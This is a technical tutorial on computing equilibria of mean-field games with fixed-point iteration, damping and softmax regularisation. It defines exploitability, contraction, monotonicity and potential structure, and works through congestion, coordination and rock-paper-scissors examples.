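# Computing equilibria of mean-field games with fictitious play, policy iteration and online mirror descent, and where each method fails

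## What an equilibrium of a mean-field game is and how far a candidate is from it

A mean-field game models a very large population of identical players who affect one another only through their overall distribution. For example, drivers care how many others take the same road, but not who they are. A single player hardly changes the distribution, so the model follows one representative player who faces the distribution of everyone else, called the *mean field*. An equilibrium is a way of behaving that is optimal for this player when the whole population behaves the same way. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) lists applications from crowd motion and epidemics to energy production and finance.

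We can write down an equilibrium by hand only in small cases. Otherwise a computer searches for one and returns a candidate, which may be an equilibrium, close to one, or far from any. To judge the candidate, we need an exact definition of equilibrium and a number for how far the candidate is from meeting it.

Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced mean-field games in papers of 2006 and 2007. Around the same time, Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines proposed approximating the equilibrium of a many-player game by solving a limiting system, an approach they called Nash certainty equivalence (Guo and Laurière, 2026, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*). Economists had studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s. Laurière and colleagues explain that a mean-field game can be described with one representative player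 and one distribution, without representing the continuum. The founders worked in continuous time with differential equations, but the iterative methods fictitious play, policy iteration and online mirror descent usually run on a discrete version with finitely many states, actions and time steps.

### The model and its two maps

Time runs over steps t = 0, 1, …, T, and the players start from a distribution μ₀ over states. At time t, a player in state s takes an action a, earns the reward rₜ(s, a, μₜ) and moves to state s′ with probability Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ). In many models, the mean field μₜ is the share of players in each state at time t; in others, it is the share in each state taking each action. A policy π sets the probability πₜ(a | s) of each action at each time and state.

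*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) uses a beach as an example. The states are 100 places around a ring, one of which has a bar. At each step a player moves one place left or right or stays put, and chance may push the player one place further. The reward is higher near the bar, slightly lower if the player moves, and decreases with the logarithm of the share of players in the same place. The crowd affects only the rewards in this example, but in an epidemic it also affects the transitions. Guo and Laurière describe a two-state model in which a healthy player who socialises catches the infection with a probability proportional to the share of infected players.

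Two maps connect policies and mean fields. The first takes a policy π to the mean field M(π) that it produces when everyone follows it. Computing it means running the population forward from μ₀:

μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ), with the sum over all s and a.

The second map goes from mean fields back to policies. For a fixed mean field μ, the representative player faces a single-agent decision problem, because the player's actions do not change μ. A policy that maximizes the player's expected reward in this problem is a *best response* to μ, and BR(μ) is the set of all best responses.

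A *mean-field equilibrium* is a pair (π, μ) such that π is in BR(μ) and μ = M(π). Equivalently, π is in BR(M(π)), meaning that π is optimal against the crowd it produces. An equilibrium policy is therefore a fixed point of M followed by BR.

Guo and Laurière prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever transitions and rewards vary continuously with the mean field. There may be several, and the theorem does not give a method for finding one. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) show in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that finding one is in general PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game between a few players with arbitrary payoffs, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. The result holds even if transitions do not depend on the mean field and rewards depend on it only linearly. A method guaranteed to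 converge fast therefore has to exploit special structure in the game, such as rewards that fall with crowding.

### Why the equilibrium matters for a game with many players

A mean-field equilibrium is useful because it is also nearly an equilibrium for real populations, which are finite, when they are large. Suppose N players all follow the equilibrium policy, each with independent randomness. By the law of large numbers, their actual distribution stays close to the mean field when N is large, and one player who deviates shifts it only slightly. Since deviating gains nothing in the mean-field game, it gains almost nothing here. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) proves a version of this for continuous rewards and transitions. For any tolerance, once the population is large enough, no player can gain more than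 the tolerance by switching to another policy that depends on the time and the player's own state.

Yardim and colleagues bound how much a player can gain by deviating from the mean-field policy in a game with N players. The bound is a constant times 1/√N when rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate with the mean field. The constant grows with the horizon, and the growth can be exponential, but only if the mean field affects the transitions. Yardim and colleagues also build a game with six states and two actions in which a chance imbalance between left and right, of order 1/√N at the start, grows about fivefold every two steps until the whole population is on one side. In that game, a player can gain substantially by deviating unless N is at least of order 2 to the power of the horizon. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in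 Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) reports experiments on four one-shot games, which have no transitions, with 20, 100 and 1,000 players learning independently. The final gain from deviating was smaller in the larger populations.

### Q-functions and softmax policies

Finding a best response takes one sweep backwards through time. For a fixed mean field μ, the *Q-function* of a policy π is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at time t and following π afterwards. At time T it equals the final reward. Before that,

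Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a, μₜ) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ) Vₜ₊₁(s′), with the sum over s′,

where Vₜ₊₁(s′), the *value* of state s′, is the average of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that π takes there. Replace this average by the maximum over a′ and the recursion yields the optimal Q-function instead. A policy that takes an action with the highest optimal Q-value at every time and state is a best response. Fictitious play needs the version with the maximum, while policy iteration and online mirror descent make do with the average.

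If two actions tie for the highest optimal Q-value, any mixture of them is a best response, and the backward sweep doesn't determine which mixture to use. Equilibria often occur at such ties. Near a tie, a tiny change in the mean field can switch the best response from one action to the other.

A *softmax policy* removes the jump by picking each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / τ), where τ is the *temperature*. For two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 puts 73% of the probability on the better action, and a temperature of 0.1 puts 99.995% on it. Softmax loses at most τ log n in expected Q-value at each decision among n actions, because it maximises the expected Q-value plus τ times the entropy of the choice, and that entropy is at most log n. For two actions, the bound is about 0.69τ.

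### Finite horizon and stationary games

Everything so far concerns the *finite-horizon* setting, in which the population starts from a given μ₀ and its distribution may change at every step. *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations Research* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2024) describes this as the most commonly studied setting for mean-field games.

The *stationary discounted* setting has no last step. A reward n steps ahead is weighted by γⁿ, for a discount factor γ below 1. The mean field is a single distribution μ that stays constant even as individual players change state, so a policy need not depend on time. At equilibrium, the policy is a best response to μ, and μ stays unchanged when everyone follows the policy. The representative player starts from μ, so the starting distribution is part of the solution rather than an input.

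The distinction between finite-horizon and stationary games matters when applying a theorem. The convergence results that Yardim and colleagues list for fictitious play and online mirror descent under monotone rewards are for the finite horizon, whereas *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms only on stationary games. With a finite horizon, one forward sweep computes M(π), but in a stationary game M(π) is itself the solution of a fixed-point equation. Yardim and colleagues show that solving this equation, even for one given policy, can be PPAD-complete when the crowd affects the transitions. Laurière and colleagues also describe an intermediate model that keeps a given μ₀ but lets players interact through a discounted average of the distributions over time, so that a time-independent policy is again enough.

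### Exploitability

Write J(π; μ) for the expected total reward of a player who follows π against the mean field μ. The *exploitability* of π is

φ(π) = max J(π′; M(π)) − J(π; M(π)), with the maximum over all policies π′.

The exploitability of a policy π is the most one player could gain by deviating while everyone else continues with π, so that the crowd's distribution stays at M(π). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy. In a finite-horizon game with a known model, computing it takes three sweeps: one forward to get M(π), one backward that maximizes over actions, and one backward that averages over actions under π. This doesn't require knowing the equilibrium, so exploitability is more practical than the distance between the candidate and the true solution.

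An identity that Guo and Laurière prove for decision problems makes the number easier to read. Let V and Q be the optimal value and Q-function against M(π), and let μ = M(π). Then

φ(π) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) [Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s, a)], with the sum over all t, s and a.

Each term multiplies the share of players who take action a in state s at time t by how much less that action earns than the best one, so the largest terms show where a failed run goes wrong. States that nobody visits contribute nothing, so a policy can have zero exploitability and still choose bad actions there. The identity also implies that if π is the softmax policy for the optimal Q-function against π's own mean field, its exploitability over the whole game is at most (T + 1) τ log n.

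Exploitability depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes it ten times larger but does not change the equilibria. Perrin and colleagues therefore compare it with a reference point, such as the exploitability of the initial policy. They add that dividing by this value has the drawback of making the result depend on that policy.

### Three one-shot games

A *one-shot game* has a single state and a single decision. The mean field is the share of players who choose each action, and exploitability reduces to the reward of the best action minus the population's average reward. Three such games are small enough to solve by hand and pose most of the difficulties that larger games do.

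The first example is a congestion game, a one-shot version of one from Cui and Koeppl. Players go left (L) or right (R), and each player's reward is minus the share of players who made the same choice, so r(L) = −(mass on L) and r(R) = −(mass on R). In the only equilibrium, half the players go each way and both actions earn −1/2. Because the actions tie, "always go left" is also a best response to that mean field. It is not an equilibrium, because if everyone adopts it, the mean field moves to the left. The average reward is then −1, while going right would earn 0, so the exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. More generally, if a share p of at least one half goes left, the exploitability is p(2p − 1), which is 0.12 at p = 0.6.

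In the coordination game, the reward for an action grows with the mass of players who choose it. If x is the mass on L, the rewards are r(L) = 2x and r(R) = 1 − x. The game has three equilibria, at x = 1, where everyone chooses L and gets a reward of 2, at x = 0, where everyone chooses R and gets 1, and at x = 1/3, where both actions give 2/3.

| Mass on L | r(L) | r(R) | Average reward | Exploitability |
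|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Exploitability is zero at all three equilibria, although the average reward is three times as high at the best as at the worst. Exploitability can also rise as the population approaches an equilibrium. When the population moves steadily from x = 0.4 to the equilibrium at x = 1, exploitability rises from 0.12 to 1/3 before it falls to zero.

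The last game is rock-paper-scissors, played against the whole population at once. A win gains w, a defeat loses c, a draw is worth nothing, and both w and c are positive:

r(rock) = w × (mass on scissors) − c × (mass on paper)

r(paper) = w × (mass on rock) − c × (mass on scissors)

r(scissors) = w × (mass on paper) − c × (mass on rock)

Magnino and colleagues include the balanced case w = c = 1 in their benchmark, with the three options as states. Laurière and colleagues print that case with winners and losers exchanged, so rock beats paper and the cycle runs in the opposite direction. For any w and c, the only equilibrium has one third of the players on each option, and each player earns (w − c)/3. If everyone plays rock, the average reward is 0 and a deviator who plays paper earns w, so the exploitability is w. The ratio of w to c strongly affects whether a learning method converges to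 the equilibrium.

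## Finding out what kind of game one has

Convergence proofs for iterative methods assume properties of the game, most of which a user can check before running anything. Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, name contraction and monotonicity as the two conditions that computational work mostly relies on. Potential structure can help when both fail, as it does in the coordination game.

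### Contraction

The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is to pick a mean field μ, compute a best response to it, compute the mean field which that policy produces, and repeat. If every mean field has only one best response, each round applies the map Γ(μ) = M(BR(μ)). The game is *contractive* if there is a constant κ below 1 such that

‖Γ(μ) − Γ(μ′)‖ ≤ κ ‖μ − μ′‖ for all mean fields μ and μ′.

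One round then brings any two mean fields closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the game has exactly one equilibrium and the iteration approaches it geometrically. With κ = 1/2, ten rounds cut the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of about a thousand.

Guo and Laurière give a condition that guarantees a finite-horizon game is contractive. Let L be the rate at which the best response changes with the mean field, and K the rate at which the transitions do. The game has a unique equilibrium if L times the sum of (K + number of states × number of actions)ᵏ over k = 0, …, T is below 1. With two states, two actions and T = 10, that sum is about 1.4 million even if the crowd does not affect the transitions, so the best response would have to be almost constant. A game can be contractive without meeting this condition.

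Almost no finite game is contractive unless one policy is best against every mean field, mainly because best responses in finite games jump from one policy to another as the mean field changes. None of the three one-shot games is contractive. In the congestion game, the best response is L when a mass of 0.49 plays L and R when a mass of 0.51 does, so two nearly identical mean fields end up at opposite extremes after one round.

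### Monotonicity

Write ρ(s, a) for the share of players in state s taking action a, and ρ′ for a second such distribution. Lasry and Lions's monotonicity condition requires that, at every time t and for every ρ and ρ′,

Σ [ρ(s, a) − ρ′(s, a)] [rₜ(s, a, ρ) − rₜ(s, a, ρ′)] ≤ 0, with the sum over all s and a.

The game is *weakly monotone* if this holds, and *strictly monotone* if the sum is below zero whenever ρ and ρ′ differ. Roughly, rewards must fall where mass arrives, relative to where it leaves. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, study one-shot games of this kind and describe them as having "self-defeating externalities", meaning that when players switch, the options they abandon improve by more than the options they join. Papers that use costs instead of rewards, such as *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026),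 reverse the sign, so it helps to check which convention a theorem uses.

The check becomes easier when the reward splits into a part ψ(s, a) that ignores the crowd and a part g(s, μ) that depends on the state distribution μ. The first part cancels, which leaves

Σ [μ(s) − μ′(s)] [g(s, μ) − g(s, μ′)] ≤ 0, with the sum over all s.

If g depends only on the share of players in the player's own state, and falls as that share grows, no term can be positive. The beach game with its logarithmic crowding penalty passes for this reason.

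Not every aversion to crowds makes a game monotone. Suppose the penalty for a player on the 100-place ring is the total share of the population in the player's own place and the two places next to it. Compare a crowd spread evenly over the 50 even-numbered places with one spread evenly over the 50 odd-numbered places. Against the first crowd, the penalty is 1/50 in an even place and 2/50 in an odd place, so a player does better in the places the crowd already occupies. The sum for these two crowds is +0.04, so the game is not monotone. If the neighbouring places count only half as much as the player's own, the sum is never positive for any two crowds, and the game is weakly monotone.

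Strict monotonicity implies that there is only one equilibrium, and for one-shot games the proof is short. Let μ and μ′ both be equilibria, and write r(a, μ) for the reward of action a. Because μ is an equilibrium, a player who faces μ cannot gain by choosing actions with the probabilities in μ′:

Σ [μ(a) − μ′(a)] r(a, μ) ≥ 0.

The same holds with μ and μ′ exchanged:

Σ [μ′(a) − μ(a)] r(a, μ′) ≥ 0.

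Adding the two gives

Σ [μ(a) − μ′(a)] [r(a, μ) − r(a, μ′)] ≥ 0.

Strict monotonicity makes this sum negative unless μ = μ′, so the two equilibria are the same.

Weak monotonicity only forces the sum to be zero, so a game can have several equilibria. If all rewards are zero, for example, every distribution is an equilibrium. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) also points to counterexamples to uniqueness in continuous-time games, and finds that the condition typically determines the optimal value of the game but not the distribution of the players. *Stable Games* proves that the equilibria of a monotone one-shot game form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. A game with two isolated equilibria therefore cannot be monotone.

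In games with several states, "strict" can mean that the sum is negative whenever ρ and ρ′ differ, or only whenever their state distributions differ. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, require the first and conclude that the equilibrium is unique. But their rewards depend on the crowd only through the state distribution, so two different ρ with the same state distribution give a sum of zero, and no game with at least two actions can meet the requirement as written. A game can meet the second condition, which determines how the population moves but not necessarily the policy. Guo and Laurière let rewards depend on the full state-action distribution, which makes the first condition attainable. They prove that all equilibria then share one mean field, and that the policy is also unique if the best response to that mean field is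 unique.

### Transitions that depend on the mean field

The uniqueness proof extends to longer games by replacing μ(a) with the flow of state-action distributions over time. This requires that a player who deviates to π′ while everyone else follows π visits each state as often as the population would if everyone followed π′. The requirement is met if the transitions don't depend on the population. If they do, the deviator faces the transitions that result from the population following π, and the proof no longer applies.

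The reward check can be badly misleading in this case. Suppose each player chooses L or R at the first step. A player who chose L reaches a good state with probability equal to the mass on L, and a player who chose R reaches it with probability equal to the mass on R. The good state gives a reward of 1 and every other state gives 0. The expected reward of each choice equals the mass of players who make it, so this is a coordination game with equilibria at masses of 0, 1/2 and 1 on L. The reward check does not detect this because the rewards do not depend on the crowd, so the monotonicity sum is always zero and the game looks weakly monotone.

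In applied models, the transitions often depend on the crowd. In the epidemic game of Magnino and colleagues, the crowd affects a player only through the probability of infection. In a traffic model that Guo and Laurière describe, the number of drivers on a road determines how long a driver must wait there before moving on, and this waiting time is part of the state. Guo and Laurière's definition of monotonicity excludes such models because it requires transitions that do not depend on the mean field. Aydın and colleagues mention one framework from 2023 that drops this requirement but needs strict monotonicity. A user whose transitions depend on the crowd should assume that most theorems about monotone games do not apply.

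### Potential games

A game is a *potential game* if its rewards are the derivative of a single function F of the mean field. For rewards of the form ψ(s, a) + g(s, μ), this means g(s, μ) is the derivative of F with respect to μ(s), up to a term that does not depend on s. Moving a little mass to a state with a higher g then raises F.

This turns the search for an equilibrium into an optimization problem. When transitions do not depend on the population distribution, the state-action flows that policies can produce form a convex polytope. Any flow in this polytope that maximises the sum over time of F plus the average of ψ is an equilibrium. At such a flow, no small shift towards another flow raises the total, so no player can gain by deviating. An equilibrium need not be a maximum, since it can also be a minimum or a saddle point.

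To test for a potential, compute the matrix of derivatives G(s, s′) = ∂g(s, μ)/∂μ(s′), called the Jacobian. If F exists, G is its matrix of second derivatives and must be symmetric. The shares in μ always add up to one, so only changes that sum to zero matter. Magnino and colleagues prove that a potential exists exactly when

Σ u(s) [G(s, s′) − G(s′, s)] v(s′) = 0

for all μ and all vectors u and v whose entries sum to zero. In a one-shot game with two actions, u and v are both multiples of (1, −1) and the sum vanishes automatically. Every such game has a potential, and it takes at least three options to build one that doesn't.

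The same matrix settles monotonicity. For differentiable g, the game is weakly monotone exactly when

Σ z(s) G(s, s′) z(s′) ≤ 0

for all μ and all z that sum to zero, and it is strictly monotone if the sum is negative for every nonzero z. This quadratic form depends only on the symmetric part of G, while the potential test looks only at the antisymmetric part. A game can therefore have either property without the other. If it has both, F is concave, and every equilibrium maximises it.

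### The three test games

For one-shot games with linear rewards, the Jacobian is the matrix of reward coefficients. In the congestion game, each reward is minus the mass on the same action. If two mean fields differ by z = (d, −d), the quadratic form is −d² − d² = −2d², so the game is strictly monotone. Its potential is minus half the sum of the squared masses, which is largest at the even split.

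In the coordination game, with rewards 2x for L and 1 − x for R, the form is 2d² + d² = 3d². It is positive for any two different mean fields, so the game is the reverse of monotone. It still has a potential, F = x² + (1 − x)²/2. The two equilibria at the ends are local maxima, with F = 1 at x = 1 and F = 1/2 at x = 0, and the mixed equilibrium at x = 1/3 is the minimum, with F = 1/3. An optimiser that climbs F therefore reaches one of the ends, depending on where it starts.

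For rock-paper-scissors, let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the differences in the masses on rock, paper and scissors. Each pair of options contributes one coefficient w and one coefficient −c, so the form is

(w − c)(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃) = −½ (w − c)(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²).

The second expression follows because the differences sum to zero, so 0 = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + 2(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃). The sign depends only on whether the reward for a win is larger than the penalty for a defeat.

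The game has no potential for any positive w and c. With u = (1, −1, 0) and v = (0, 1, −1), the potential test gives −3(w + c), which matches the −6 that Magnino and colleagues report for w = c = 1. The same result follows without matrices. If the whole population moves gradually from rock to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock, the moving players gain a total of (w + c)/2 on each leg, or 3(w + c)/2 over the round trip. If a potential F existed, these gains would add up to the change in F, which is zero for a trip that ends where it began.

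| Game | Quadratic form | Monotone | Potential | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | −2d² | Strictly | Yes, concave | 1 |
| Coordination | 3d² | Reversed | Yes, convex | 3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, w > c | Negative | Strictly | No | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, w = c | 0 | Weakly | No | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, w < c | Positive | Reversed | No | 1 |

Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium in every row, so neither weak monotonicity nor a failed check implies that there are several.

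### Testing without a formula

Many games exist only as a simulator. For two policies π and π′, one can still estimate four expected rewards and combine them:

D(π, π′) = J(π; M(π)) + J(π′; M(π′)) − J(π; M(π′)) − J(π′; M(π)).

Perolat and colleagues show that D is never positive in a weakly monotone game. For "always rock" and "always paper" in rock-paper-scissors, D = 0 + 0 + c − w, in agreement with the quadratic form. One positive value that clearly exceeds the simulation error proves that the game is not monotone. If the transitions depend on the crowd, D can still show that the equilibrium mean field is unique. The equilibrium inequalities still imply that D is at least zero for two equilibria, so a game in which D is negative for all policies with different mean fields has only one equilibrium mean field. The convergence theorems do not follow, however.

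Passing the test on random samples proves much less. One example is the ring on which players dislike everyone within one step. If the difference between two crowds is drawn as independent normal noise, shifted to sum to zero, the chance that the pair reveals the violation is below one in a million, because only patterns close to strictly alternating full and empty places reveal it. Thousands of random pairs would therefore almost certainly all pass.

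It is better to search for the worst direction. One can estimate G by moving a small mass from one state to another and recording how the rewards change. The worst direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of the average of G and its transpose, restricted to directions that sum to zero. On the ring this eigenvalue is +1 and the eigenvector is the alternating pattern. If the rewards are linear in the mean field, G is the same everywhere, so one calculation is enough to test monotonicity, though rounding error can make weak and strict monotonicity hard to tell apart. If they are not linear, a positive eigenvalue at one mean field with mass on every state disproves monotonicity, but negative eigenvalues at a sample of mean fields don't rule out a positive one elsewhere. One can test for a potential in the same way, using the difference between G and its transpose instead of their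 average.

Contraction fails if any two mean fields end up further apart after one round. In a one-shot game, if two runs from different starting points end at different equilibria and the midpoint of those equilibria has positive exploitability, the game is not even weakly monotone. The coordination game is an example, since the midpoint of its two pure equilibria has an exploitability of 0.25.

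### Why no method works on every game

If all the checks fail, a method may still succeed on a particular game, but there is no general method to fall back on. Yardim and colleagues' PPAD-completeness result holds even for games with two time steps. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) explains that a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-hard problem would yield one for every problem in the class, and researchers conjecture that no such algorithm exists. Each round of fictitious play, policy iteration or online mirror descent takes polynomial time when the model is known, so unless P = PPAD, no polynomial number of rounds can be enough for all games.

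Yardim and colleagues turn any two-player game into a mean-field game with linear rewards. Half of the population plays the first player and half the second. At the first step, each member picks a strategy and moves to a state that represents it. At the second step, the member earns what that strategy would earn on average against the other half. Solving this mean-field game solves the two-player game. The required accuracy is part of the input, so the result does not rule out a method whose running time grows polynomially in the inverse of the tolerance. For somewhat more general rewards, built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, the problem is already hard when the tolerance is a fixed constant divided by the number of states.

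The monotonicity check separates easy from hard cases within this construction. Let A and B be the two players' payoff tables, and let y and z be the differences between two crowds in the first and second half. The monotonicity sum is proportional to Σ y(i) [A(i, j) + B(i, j)] z(j). If the two-player game is zero-sum, the sum is zero, and linear programming solves the game in polynomial time. If the sum is nonzero for some y and z, it is positive for either y or −y, so the game is not monotone. Aydın and colleagues give a method for weakly monotone games in general, provided that transitions do not depend on the crowd and rewards change at a bounded rate. It solves one convex quadratic program per iteration, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n iterations, even when there are several equilibria.

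## Repeated best response and why it seldom converges

*Fixed-point iteration* alternates between computing a best response to the current mean field and computing the mean field that this response produces. It can start from any mean field, such as the one that the uniformly random policy produces. If two successive mean fields are equal, the method has found an exact equilibrium, because the latest policy is a best response to the mean field it produces. Fictitious play, policy iteration and online mirror descent each modify one of these two steps because the unmodified method does not converge on many games.

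In the congestion game, suppose 60% of the players start on L. Then L earns −0.6 and R earns −0.4, so the best response is to always go right. Once everyone is on R, the best response is to always go left, and the population alternates between the two forever. Each of these policies has an exploitability of 1, compared with 0.12 at the starting point. Every start except an even split ends in the same cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a population on rock likewise moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

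Larger games show the same behaviour. Guo and Laurière simulate a crowd in a concert room, modelled as a 15 × 15 grid with two attractive points on the bottom wall and a logarithmic penalty for crowded cells. The game is weakly monotone, but fixed-point iteration oscillated at high exploitability over 1,000 rounds.

### Why the combined map does not contract

When several best responses tie, a program needs a rule for choosing one. The usual rules take the first optimal action or split the probability evenly among the optimal actions, so they can select from only a finite set of policies. For any such rule, Cui and Koeppl prove that the map Γ from one mean field to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz. A contraction is Lipschitz, so Γ can contract only if it is constant.

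If Γ is not constant, there is a smallest distance δ > 0 between two different outputs, because finitely many policies produce finitely many mean fields. We can take two mean fields with different outputs and divide the line segment between them into N equal pieces. At least one pair of neighbouring points must then have different outputs. These outputs are at least δ apart, but the points are only 1/N of the original distance apart. Since N can be as large as we like, no constant bounds the ratio of output distance to input distance.

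Magnino and colleagues prove a related result for stationary games. If every mean field has exactly one best response, and that response varies continuously with the mean field, then the same policy is the best response to every mean field. A unique best response must be deterministic, because if a mixture of two actions were optimal, each action alone would be optimal too. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, and the set of mean fields is connected, so a best response that varies continuously cannot change from one policy to another.

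Their example of such a game has two states. A player can stay or switch at a cost of C, and also incurs a cost of α times the share of players in the same state. With probability 0.1, the player instead moves to a random state. Staying costs at most α/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor, so staying is always best if C is larger. The random moves then leave half the players in each state, and fixed-point iteration finds this equilibrium in one round.

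### A map that does not contract can still converge

Cui and Koeppl point out that repeated best response can converge even when Γ is not a contraction. In the coordination game, Γ jumps at x = 1/3, so it is not a contraction. Yet if more than a third of the players start on L, the best response is L, everyone moves there, and the run stops at an equilibrium after one round. If fewer than a third start on L, the run stops at the equilibrium on R, also after one round.

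Because the set of policies is finite, a run with a deterministic selection rule and exact computation must eventually repeat a mean field, and from then on it repeats everything that followed. It therefore ends either at an equilibrium or in a cycle. A program that always takes the first optimal action can only reach equilibria with deterministic policies. The congestion game and rock-paper-scissors have no such equilibria, so the program cannot converge in either game from any starting point.

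### Damping

One repair is *damped* fixed-point iteration, which moves the mean field only part of the way in each round. It computes a best response π to the current mean field μ, then replaces μ with (1 − α)μ + α M(π), where α is the update rate. Setting α = 1 gives the plain method, and shrinking α like 1/k over the rounds gives fictitious play.

With a constant α, damping shrinks the oscillation in the congestion game but does not remove it. At α = 0.1, the mass on L ends up alternating between 10/19 ≈ 0.526 and 9/19 ≈ 0.474. The distance from the equilibrium is about α/4 for small α, but a smaller α also slows the approach. The policy that the program returns matters just as much, because the latest best response is still "always left" or "always right", with an exploitability of 1, while the policy that matches the damped mean field has an exploitability of 0.03.

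Guo and Laurière give a condition under which damping does converge. Let Φ(μ) be the mean field that the chosen response to μ produces, and let G(μ) = μ − Φ(μ) be the *residual*, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. Suppose there are constants m > 0 and ℓ such that, for all μ and μ′,

⟨G(μ) − G(μ′), μ − μ′⟩ ≥ m ‖μ − μ′‖² and ‖G(μ) − G(μ′)‖ ≤ ℓ ‖μ − μ′‖.

One damped round replaces μ with μ − αG(μ). Expanding the square shows that each round multiplies the squared distance between two mean fields by at most 1 − 2αm + α²ℓ². This factor is below 1 when 0 < α < 2m/ℓ², so the iteration converges geometrically to a unique fixed point for any such α ≤ 1.

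The first inequality fails if the response amplifies a change in the mean field, as it does at the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game, where no update rate helps. The second requires Φ to be Lipschitz. By Cui and Koeppl's theorem, the usual best-response rules satisfy this requirement only if Φ is constant, so in practice the result applies to smoother responses. This fits the concert-room experiment, where Guo and Laurière damped exact best responses with α = 0.01. Exploitability kept falling when the players' moves were partly random but began to oscillate when they were not.

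### Softmax and entropy-regularised responses

The other standard repair removes the jump itself. *Boltzmann iteration* computes the optimal Q-function against the current mean field and then uses the policy

π(a | s) proportional to q(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / τ),

where q is a *reference policy* that gives every action positive probability. If q is uniform, this is the softmax policy. (Applying the softmax to the current policy's own Q-function instead gives a form of policy iteration.)

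A Boltzmann policy does not account for the player's randomisation at later steps. *Entropy regularisation* does, by subtracting τ log(π(a | s) / q(a | s)) from the player's reward for choosing action a in state s. The best response then has the same form, but with a Q-function in which τ log Σ q(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / τ) replaces the maximum over actions. In one-shot games the two policies coincide. A policy that is optimal for the regularised objective against its own mean field is a *regularised equilibrium*. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) describes how regularisation makes the best response unique and smooth but moves the solution away from the equilibria of the original game.

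Cui and Koeppl prove that for Lipschitz rewards and transitions, both versions contract once the temperature is high enough. Apart from a technical lower limit, it is enough that τ exceeds

½ n(n − 1) · K_Q · K_M · (q_max / q_min)²,

where n is the number of actions, K_Q is the rate at which Q-values change with the mean field, K_M is the rate at which the mean field changes with the policy, and q_max and q_min are the largest and smallest probabilities in the reference policy.

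The symmetric congestion game does not show the drawback of this repair, because its softmax fixed point is the even split at every temperature. In their experiments, Cui and Koeppl double the penalty on R, so that r(L) = −x and r(R) = −2(1 − x), where x is the mass on L, and the equilibrium is x = 2/3. Their bound guarantees convergence for τ > 1, and they observed convergence from about τ = 0.7. The slope of the softmax response at its fixed point gives a threshold of about 0.73.

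The table lists the fixed points for a uniform reference policy, whose exploitability is 0.25. The last column follows from the slope of the response, which is at most 3/(4τ) in absolute value.

| Temperature τ | Mass on L at the fixed point | Exploitability there | Damped iteration contracts for α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.123 | up to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.081 | below 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.631 | 0.040 | below 0.42 |
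| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.021 | below 0.23 |

Undamped Boltzmann iteration enters a cycle at the three lower temperatures. Combining softmax with damping reaches more accurate fixed points than softmax alone, but takes smaller steps.

*Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. On a continuous-time version of the left-right game, regularised fixed-point iteration converged at a temperature of 1 but oscillated at 0.1, where a damped version still converged. The paper calls the damped version fictitious play, although its averaging weight is constant. On a randomly generated game, damping worked down to a temperature of 0.002 and failed at 0.001. In the paper's epidemic model, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 10 increased the share of infected players, so the regularisation bias can change the quantity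 a user wants to predict.

As the temperature τ goes to zero, regularised equilibria become approximate equilibria of the original game, and as τ grows, they approach the reference policy. There may be no temperature that is both high enough for convergence and low enough for accuracy. Cui and Koeppl studied a game in which taxis choose between two regions of a map and the uniform reference policy has an exploitability of about 35. They found no temperature that gave both convergence and a good policy.

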